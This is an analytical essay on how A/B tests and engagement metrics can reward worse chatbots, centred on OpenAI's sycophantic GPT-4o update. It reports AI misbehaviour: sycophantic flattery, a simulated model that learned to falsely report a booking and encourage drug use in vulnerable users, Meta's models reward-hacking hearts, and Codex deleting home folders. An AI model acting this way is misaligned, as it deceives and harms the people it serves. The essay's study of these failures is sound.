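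The evidence for this episode is good but incomplete, since Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not independently confirm the replies quoted in the post, though Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Approval figures would not have given a clear warning either. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that 77% of user feedback was favorable in the first week of the wider release, while journalists were encountering the hostile behavior.

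### From a complaint to a cause

Deciding which complaints need investigation, or triage, starts with recording what each user was running. A useful report includes the model, the program's build number, the settings, the user's arm in any A/B test and the servers that handled the request.

These labels can make a faint signal obvious. Suppose a million people use a service, and 1,000 of them complain about quality in an ordinary week. A fault then affects 8,000 users (0.8%), and 1% of them complain about it. The company receives 80 extra complaints, an increase of 8%, which might be chance or the effect of one popular post. But if the reports identify which servers handled the requests, and the same 8,000 users stay on the faulty ones, engineers will see 88 complaints from a group that normally sends 8.

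OpenAI added labels of this kind in October 2025, after weeks of complaints about Codex, its programming assistant. The company's main product metrics had shown no immediate evidence of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off, which left fewer configurations to tell apart.

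Once reports carry labels, the company can compare complaint rates between the arms of a test. This largely solves the problem of imitation, in which a widely shared post prompts many others to complain. Let $b$ be the share of users who have something to complain about on the old version, $h$ the additional share on the new one, and $q$ the chance that such a user files a report. The ratio of the two complaint rates is

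$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{q(b+h)}{qb} = 1 + \frac{h}{b}$$

If a popular post triples $q$, complaints triple in both arms and the ratio stays the same. The comparison works only if users in both arms are equally ready to report faults. People who know they have the new version may look harder for faults, so the comparison is more trustworthy when the company hasn't told users which version they have.

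Comparing groups can also reveal the cause of a habit that no test had looked for. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then checked for verbal habits, and included "goblin" because a safety researcher had come across the word a few times. Its use had risen by 175%. Months later, OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

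OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures when it trained the "Nerdy" personality, and the habit had spread to replies that did not use that personality. Retiring "Nerdy" therefore did not fully solve the problem. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor.

Sometimes complaints have several small causes. The Codex team found, for example, that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that answers got worse when the program repeatedly summarized a long conversation to make room for more. A separate bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Users had also complained of slowness. Replies had become faster overall, but in some of the sessions users complained about, the model was retrying tasks and waiting longer each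 time, so their work did take longer. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a user had demanded a return to the late August version, but reverting would not have changed the hardware or the length of conversations.

The next step is to try to reproduce the problem, which helps distinguish a bug from an unlucky answer. When a Hacker News user told Cherny that Claude rushed its work even at high effort, Cherny asked for the ID of a reported session to check whether this was a fault or normal variation. Another user promptly posted several IDs.

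A few reports can be enough if the harm is severe and the circumstances are distinctive. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted files, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of the Codex team (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers without protective limits. The model would try to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then delete the home folder by mistake.

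Reproducible examples can also save a company a long search. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, is a user's own account of a fault that OpenAI shipped on October 1, 2025, in a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. OpenAI's investigation, published on October 31, had not found it. On January 8, 2026, the user submitted the cause, measurements and a way to reproduce the problem, and the fix is dated the following day.

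Finally, engineers should turn the reproduced case into a test, so they can check later releases without waiting for complaints. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A test for an intermittent fault must run many times. By the rule of three, if a prompt triggers the fault on one attempt in 50, engineers need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

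## Why did an A/B test approve the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its A/B tests. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because it flattered people. OpenAI published a detailed account of how this happened on May 2. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), gives another, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers had identified the problem before launch.

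### How OpenAI chose the version called HH

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one updated model. The April changes were meant to improve GPT-4o's use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, partly by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. If so, tests of the separate changes could not have revealed the problem, and OpenAI's first chance to catch it was its review of the combined model.

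Engineers made many candidates for the update with slightly different training recipes, then A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one candidate, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

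A result like this shows which version users prefer, but not why. OpenAI had acknowledged this limit in August 2024, when its *Model Release Notes* announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer but added that the company was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

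OpenAI's own account is milder. The company acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The two accounts may describe the same unease, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone. But a vague feeling would have given the people deciding on the launch little to weigh against the favorable figures, while a report of sycophancy would have been a specific warning about behavior already discouraged by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should act.

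OpenAI had no deployment test that could quantify that warning. It was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's own tone or views, but had not made either part of its launch process. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, whereas a flattering model can harm users who have no bad intent. A suitable kind of test existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

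OpenAI therefore had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to withhold HH, an update with good evaluation and A/B test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, has some sympathy for OpenAI. Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and notes that researchers are used to trusting a measurement over a gut feeling. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that a company should not launch a model that seems wrong to its testers until it knows why. The latter argument is stronger in this case because HH was a routine update. Delaying it by a week would have done little harm, and even a modest chance that the testers were right would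 have justified the delay.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing HH |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the rollback |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Completed the rollback |

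OpenAI completed the release in about a day, so it had almost no time to detect a behavioral fault while only some users were exposed. A day is long enough to notice crashes, but too short for most complaints to arrive and for staff to interpret them. The two days of monitoring came after the release was complete, so they could shorten the episode but not limit how many people used the new version.

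A slower release would have exposed far fewer people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If OpenAI had held HH at 5% of users over that weekend, about 25 million people would have been on the new version. That many users would still have produced plenty of screenshots of strange replies, so the company would probably have learned of the problem almost as soon.

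OpenAI expected users to find the update subtle. Its April 25 release notes described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." That sounds like a favorable description of the eagerness that had bothered the Model Behavior team.

OpenAI's first fix, late on Sunday, was a new system prompt. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison showing that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the behavior, but the company later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary measure during the rollback. Other observers told Willison that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

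The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

### Why test users approved what the public mocked

Complaints began as soon as HH was public. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

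OpenAI has said that the A/B test's aggregate measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail. This is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't account for why people in the test liked a model that others ridiculed. The likely reasons for that are inferences, and some have better support than others.

One likely reason is that users in the test judged replies to their own messages. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a post quoted by Lambert that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Schulman was discussing how companies collect preferences for training, but the same applies to an A/B test. Someone who has just described a business plan may find praise for it perceptive, even when people with no stake in the plan can see from a screenshot that it is bad.

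Users in the test also saw only their own conversations, where a single enthusiastic reply may look like a fair response to a good idea. Readers can see that the model praises everything when hundreds of people post similar replies to very different ideas. This fits Noshin and colleagues' finding that users detect flattery by comparing answers across models, versions and wordings.

The public also asked different questions. To Vima describes users on X and Reddit baiting the model into ridiculous answers, whereas most people in an A/B test presumably asked for ordinary help. Lambert suggests that HH may have been a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all conversations could rise even though the model had become much worse for people who needed candid advice.

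Users' tastes also differed. VentureBeat reports that after the rollback Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, acknowledged that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich style, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it cringeworthy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Neither they nor OpenAI gives figures showing that the average user disliked HH, so the A/B test may have measured average approval correctly.

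Experiments suggest that people approve of sycophancy in their own conversations. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated a sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies in which participants rated an objective persona significantly lower on respect than an ordinary model or two sycophantic ones. Conversation length barely differed, averaging 3.57 exchanges with the objective persona and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one. A company that compared these models by user approval would therefore have favored the sycophantic ones, and message counts would hardly have helped it detect the sycophancy.

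Other evidence suggests that people notice extreme flattery even without seeing a pattern across many users. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had participants judge replies, ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", in scenarios about personal and work conflicts. They recognized the stronger flattery, and in most conditions they found the most flattering replies less warm than milder ones. If HH had been extremely flattering in every conversation, at least some of the A/B measures should have gotten worse. Perhaps its typical reply was only moderately flattering and the screenshots showed the extremes. People may also tolerate flattery about their own lives more than flattery about a scenario researchers give them.

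The public may have caught HH only because its flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered users more subtly might have passed the A/B test and escaped public mockery.

### The version that OpenAI restored

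OpenAI returned users to GG, the version it had released on March 27, which it described as more balanced than HH. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include GG. To Vima also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

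Willison noted on March 27 that the newly released GG had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. OpenAI therefore had favorable preference data for both the version it withdrew and the one it restored.

Some of the trouble may have started even earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's proposed monitoring method would have detected the increase in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before HH. The trend shows that users' emotional relationship with the model was changing long before the April update. It doesn't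 prove that the earliest GPT-4o flattered people, because attachment is not the same as sycophancy and the posts measure only what people think is worth writing about.

The rollback thus removed HH's changes but left the sycophancy already in GG. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025.

GG's sycophancy probably distorted the A/B test as well. The control for HH was presumably GG, the version then in general use, which already gave too many sycophantic replies. Even if OpenAI had counted such replies, it would have learned only how HH compared with GG. To judge whether either version was acceptable, the company would have needed an absolute limit on sycophancy.

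### Was the test too small, or did it measure the wrong thing?

OpenAI called its A/B tests small, but its report doesn't give the number of users or the duration. On a service with 500 million weekly users, even a test on 0.1% of them would include 500,000 people. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, which may provide more details.

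Even a very small test could have detected an increase in common flattery if OpenAI had measured it. Suppose a classifier had flagged 5% of conversations with the old version as sycophantic and 10% with HH. Detecting that difference with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would have required about 430 independent conversations in each arm. Detecting a rise in the daily return rate from 50% to 50.5% with the same error rates would have required about 157,000 users in each arm.

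A larger test of the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice. Suppose users prefer the flattering version in 51% of side-by-side choices. If $n$ is the number of independent choices and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the flattering version wins a majority is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.51 - 0.50}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi(0.02\sqrt{n})$$

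With 1,000 choices, the flattering version wins the test about 74% of the time, and with 100,000 it is almost certain to win. More data reduces chance errors, but it can't correct a measure that ranks the worse model higher.

A small test could easily have missed an increase in replies that confirmed a user's delusions, because such replies are rare. A larger test would have helped only if OpenAI had been looking for them, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

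The test may also have been too short. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which suggests that users would eventually have tired of HH. But HH could also have passed a longer test of ratings and return visits. People inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping to produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, To Vima reports, and many users protested when the company tried to remove it. HH was more flattering than the earlier versions, though, so its appeal might have faded faster.

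The record, including OpenAI's own account, fits the other explanation much better, which is that the company measured the wrong thing. Lambert quotes a remark by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, generally because the company is measuring the wrong thing. In April 2025 the anecdotes were the testers' impressions, which OpenAI had before the launch.

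This could have happened without anyone wanting a flattering chatbot. Lambert writes that many respected people in AI suspected OpenAI of making the change deliberately, but considers it a training and evaluation error. Leading figures in shaping model behavior at several companies told Lambert that increasing user retention was not among their concerns. That is compatible with the Times's account that the return rate was important at OpenAI, because a company that chooses among candidates partly by how often users return can select a model that keeps people coming back even though nobody trained it to do so.

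OpenAI acted quickly when it did have a relevant signal. In June 2025 it released an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, meant to improve the length of replies. Less than a week later, it announced that it was rolling the update back because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

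## How can engagement metrics reward a worse model?

Engagement metrics, such as messages sent or days active, measure how much people use a product. They can rise because the product has become worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. People in that group made over 10% more distinct queries each, and revenue per user rose by over 30%.

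### The Bing fault

At the time, the top goals of Bing's executives were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, and the bug appeared to advance both. People who got poor results had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. If Bing had chosen versions by these figures, its engineers would have had a reason to damage the results on purpose.

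To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test can't measure a change's effect on the number of users, because the company decides how many go into each arm. The number of queries per session should usually fall when search improves, because people find what they want in fewer tries, but it also falls when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues want to increase sessions per user, because satisfied users come back more often.

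Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.3, and some annoyed users come back less often, so sessions per user fall to 9.6. The total is now about 22 queries, so someone who looks only at the total would see a 10% gain and miss the 4% drop in sessions per user.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion, the measure a company uses to choose between versions. Revenue still mattered, but only if raising it did not reduce sessions per user.

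The same split works for a chatbot, with messages per conversation in place of queries per session and return visits in place of sessions per user. A company applying Bing's lesson would distrust message counts and prefer the return rate, which is close to what OpenAI says it does.

### Why people return to a chatbot

Bing's remedy assumes that people come back more often when the product serves them better. This is plausible for search because users can usually tell within a minute whether a result answered their question, can easily switch to another search engine, and have little reason to return to a page of links unless it was useful.

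A chatbot can give people other reasons to return, such as praise, company, or support in a quarrel. Users enjoy its encouragement right away but may not learn until much later whether its advice was good. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem: the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe, so developers train on whatever signal is plentiful and immediate. The return rate is a slower signal than a thumbs-up, but a visit the next day still comes long before most advice has had its effect.

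Cheng and colleagues ran experiments to test whether flattery makes people want to return to a chatbot. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot were GPT-4o with added instructions. The sycophantic version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version treated them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to use the model for similar questions on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 0.61 points, or 13%, higher for the sycophantic version.

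The same conversation made people's judgment worse by the experiment's measures. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the related experiments with imaginary conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. People didn't seem to recognize the flattery, since they called the two kinds of chatbot "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

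The 13% is not a good estimate of the effect a company would see in an A/B test, because it measures what people said they would do and compares approval with outright disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Two candidates for the same update would normally differ much less than the study's two versions did. But the sycophantic version was realistic, since according to the earlier preprint it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

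### A small model of quality and flattery

A simple model shows when choosing the version with the highest engagement will harm users. Let $V$ be the quality of a version and $F$ its flattery. Both are standard normal variables, so 0 is the average candidate and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and they are independent of each other. The decision metric is

$$M = V + bF$$

where $b$ is how much flattery raises the metric relative to quality. Users' welfare is

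$$W = V - cF$$

where $c$ is how much flattery harms them, again relative to quality. The company sees $M$ and cares, or should care, about $W$.

Because all these variables are normal, the expected welfare of a version that scores $M$ is $M$ times the covariance of $W$ and $M$, divided by the variance of $M$. The covariance is $1 - bc$ and the variance is $1 + b^2$, so

$$E[W \mid M] = M\,\frac{1 - bc}{1 + b^2}$$

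On average, a higher score means a better version if $bc$ is less than 1 and a worse one if $bc$ is greater than 1. In the second case, a company that always picks the top scorer harms its users on average.

If $b = 0.5$, flattery moves the metric half as much as quality does. A winning version that scores 2 then has an expected quality of $2/1.25 = 1.6$ and an expected flattery of $0.5 \times 2/1.25 = 0.8$. If flattery harms users as much as quality helps them ($c = 1$), expected welfare is $1.6 - 0.8 = 0.8$, and the company has made a good choice. If flattery harms users three times as much as quality helps them ($c = 3$), expected welfare is $1.6 - 2.4 = -0.8$.

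The A/B test looks the same in both cases because $c$ does not appear in the metric. Tests of reasoning or coding would not reveal the harm either, since the winner is well above average in quality. The harm comes from the flattery that was selected along with that quality.

Trying more candidates makes the outcome more extreme in whichever direction it was already going. With the same $b$:

| Candidates tested | Expected score of the winner | Expected welfare if $c = 1$ | Expected welfare if $c = 3$ |
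|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.72 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 2.80 | +1.12 | −1.12 |

A company that tests a hundred variations of a prompt therefore needs to be surer of its metric than one that tests two.

Averages over users can also hide large losses for a few of them. Suppose that $c$ is 0.5 for 98% of people but 20 for the other 2%, perhaps because they are prone to delusions. The average $c$ is 0.89, so $bc$ is well below 1 and the winner is an improvement under this model. With a score of 2, most users gain 1.2 each, but the vulnerable users lose 14.4 each.

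The model leaves out a lot. For example, it assumes that more flattery always raises the metric at the same rate, but people may tire of flattery or find it ridiculous when it's crude. For some products $b$ may even be negative, because users come back for candor. A company can estimate $b$ by testing two versions that differ mainly in flattery. Estimating $c$ is much harder because the company would have to find out what happened to people afterwards, so most of what researchers have learned from live chatbots concerns $b$.

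### When one signal both trains and judges

So far, the company has only chosen among versions whose flattery differs by chance. Training on the same signal is riskier because it changes the model in whatever way raises the signal. Suppose that training on users' ratings lowers quality by 0.2 and raises flattery by 1. With $b = 0.5$, the metric rises by $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$. With $c = 1$, welfare falls by 1.2. The winner in the earlier example could be expected to have above-average quality, but here the model scores higher after training even though its quality has fallen and it flatters users more.

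If a company trains a model on user ratings and then judges an A/B test by those same ratings, the new version will probably win. That result shows that the training worked as designed, but it is almost no evidence that the design was right. OpenAI was partly in this position with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it used thumbs ratings in both training and testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams later traced the problem to the training, where they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

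Some months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had demonstrated the danger in simulation. The researchers repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training, and at first it almost always behaved properly.

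In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn negative feedback, and over a few rounds the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use, and some gave positive feedback when it encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

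A developer would have had trouble noticing the problem, because average feedback went up and 98% of conversations were fine. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using a second model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

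The experiment shows what such training can do, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble, and the descriptions they gave the model portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible, whereas real people give weaker clues. However, they used a small model and a simple training method from 2024, and they expected stronger methods to make manipulation more effective.

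### Training on hearts at Meta

A published Meta experiment with real users shows a milder version of the same problem. Han and colleagues had trained a program to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose heart share was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning in the second week.

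Han and colleagues then used the predictor to judge new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that A/B tests later found. They concluded that, without running a live test, they could block a release that would lower the heart rate. They also used the predictor as a reward in training. They trained three versions with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, varying only the predictor's weight, and randomly assigned each user to one of the three. Each version received at least a million prompts.

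| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version that received the most hearts was the least helpful by Meta's scoring. Its replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but were about the same length. Hearts cluster at the end of conversations, so the model also learned to end them. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and it did the same after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

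This is reward hacking, in which a model raises the score it is trained on without doing what the score was meant to measure. The "bye" habit was easy to see once someone read the replies. The cheerful tone is harder to classify, because some users may prefer it. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth is hard to tell from flattery.

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means only about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller 9.7% rise only just reaches statistical significance ($p = 0.034$), and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts. The evidence for the 28% rise is much stronger.

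The correlation of 0.95 is also less reassuring than it looks, because it came from versions that Meta had not trained directly on hearts, and their heart rates could reflect many ordinary differences between models. It shows that the predictor forecasts hearts well, and the three-arm test supports this, since the version trained hardest on the predictor got the most hearts. But more hearts did not mean better replies, and Han and colleagues recognize this. They advise against judging releases by the predictor alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

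A different engagement metric would have rewarded a different bad habit. If Meta had trained the model on whether the user sends another message, saying goodbye would have lowered its score, which would have encouraged it to prolong conversations.

### Engagement as the stated goal

In another project, Meta made engagement the explicit goal for the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues, who developed the models, describe the work as a search for higher engagement without knowing in advance which changes will raise it. Most of the reward in training came from annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. The team also used programs that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select further training examples.

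Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. Of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how often people used the product during the week) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it if they used it at all).

Version 12 was the exception. Before release, the program that scores replies rated version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from Meta's own testers, the program rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the scoring program, and Nie and colleagues have since treated a score above 65% as a warning.

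Here the A/B test caught the mistake because it measured something other than the score used in training. The predictor was wrong about how users would react to version 12, and a live test can correct that kind of error because it replaces the prediction with real behavior. It cannot correct the problem with hearts, where the predictor was right about users' reactions but those reactions were a poor guide to quality.

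Some of Meta's gains may have come from making the characters better rather than from hooking people. Over the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and staying in role makes a character a better product. But the main measures of success, breadth and depth, don't show how much of the gain came from improvements like this.

### Next-day returns to a mental health chatbot

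The stakes are higher when people come to a chatbot for help. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth et al., 2026) describes how Slingshot AI used the return rate, the share of users who came back the next day, to improve Ash, its mental health support chatbot. The company changed only the system prompt. In each cycle, AI agents looked for patterns of failure in recent conversations and wrote new prompts. Clinical experts reviewed these, and one to three went into an A/B test against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The company then adopted the prompt that raised the return rate most, provided it was no less safe and no more sycophantic in automatic checks.

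Seven of eight cycles produced a winner, and the seven measured gains compound to a 29.4% rise in next-day return. Zhu and colleagues point out that the winner's curse inflates this figure. The candidate with the largest measured gain usually owes part of that gain to luck, and the total includes the luck from every winning cycle.

To remove it, they pulled each measured gain toward the average of all 19 candidates they had tested, and pulled harder when the measurement was noisier:

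$$\hat{\theta} = \mu + k(\delta - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the measured gain, $s$ its standard error, $\mu$ the average effect of a candidate (1.02%) and $\tau$ the spread of true effects (1.88%). In the first cycle, the measured gain was 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00%, so $k$ is 0.12 and the corrected gain is 1.63%. Applying the same correction to every cycle gives a total gain of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight cycles reached the usual threshold for significance on their own.

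The company has no holdout on the original prompt, because its policy forbids keeping users on a version it firmly believes is worse. The 13.2% therefore comes from linking short tests. Over the same period, next-day return across the whole product rose by 13.7%, but the app was also changing in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat the rise as confirmation.

Correcting for luck makes the estimate of $M$ more accurate, but it doesn't show whether a rise in $M$ was good for users. Two of the cycles differed on that question. In the fourth, a prompt that asked for shorter replies had an acceptable result on next-day return, but the checks flagged 13.8% of its messages as sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. The company excluded the prompt, though it would have remained a candidate if judged by return visits alone.

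In the fifth cycle, the winner was a prompt labeled "Honest over agreeable". It raised next-day return by 5.1%, or 2.6% after correction, and was one of the two results that were significant on their own. A prompt meant to make the chatbot more honest seems to have brought more of these users back. This is the best evidence from a live product that $b$ need not be large, though it comes from one prompt on one product and covers only next-day return.

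The final prompt shows how hard it is to interpret such gains. Its instructions are never to take a conversation deeper emotionally than the user has, to drop a subject when asked, and to give practical advice when the user wants it. If a user mentions a fight with a friend, Ash should ask about the fight and not speculate about a hidden fear of abandonment. This approach may well be respectful, and it passed clinical review. But a good therapist sometimes raises what a patient would prefer to avoid, and Anderson and colleagues argue that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to do this. Users would probably return more often to a chatbot that stopped prying, whether or not the prying was helping them.

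Zhu and colleagues defend using next-day return instead of a clinical questionnaire about symptoms. Many people don't fill in the questionnaire, those who do are not typical, and symptoms change too slowly to measure for each new prompt. Next-day return is available for everyone, and Ash's heavier users have shown greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. They add that a chatbot has to keep enough users before anyone can measure its long-term effect. These are good reasons to watch the return rate. The link with depression scores is weaker support for maximizing it, because people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep up a daily habit, and the link across users may not hold for the extra visits that a new prompt produces.

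### Usefulness and growth targets

Return visits are a fairly good measure of usefulness. A chatbot that invents facts, forgets what it was told or takes a minute to answer will lose users to competitors, and its return rate will fall even if nobody gives feedback. People also return to a good doctor or library. OpenAI relies on this argument. It says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

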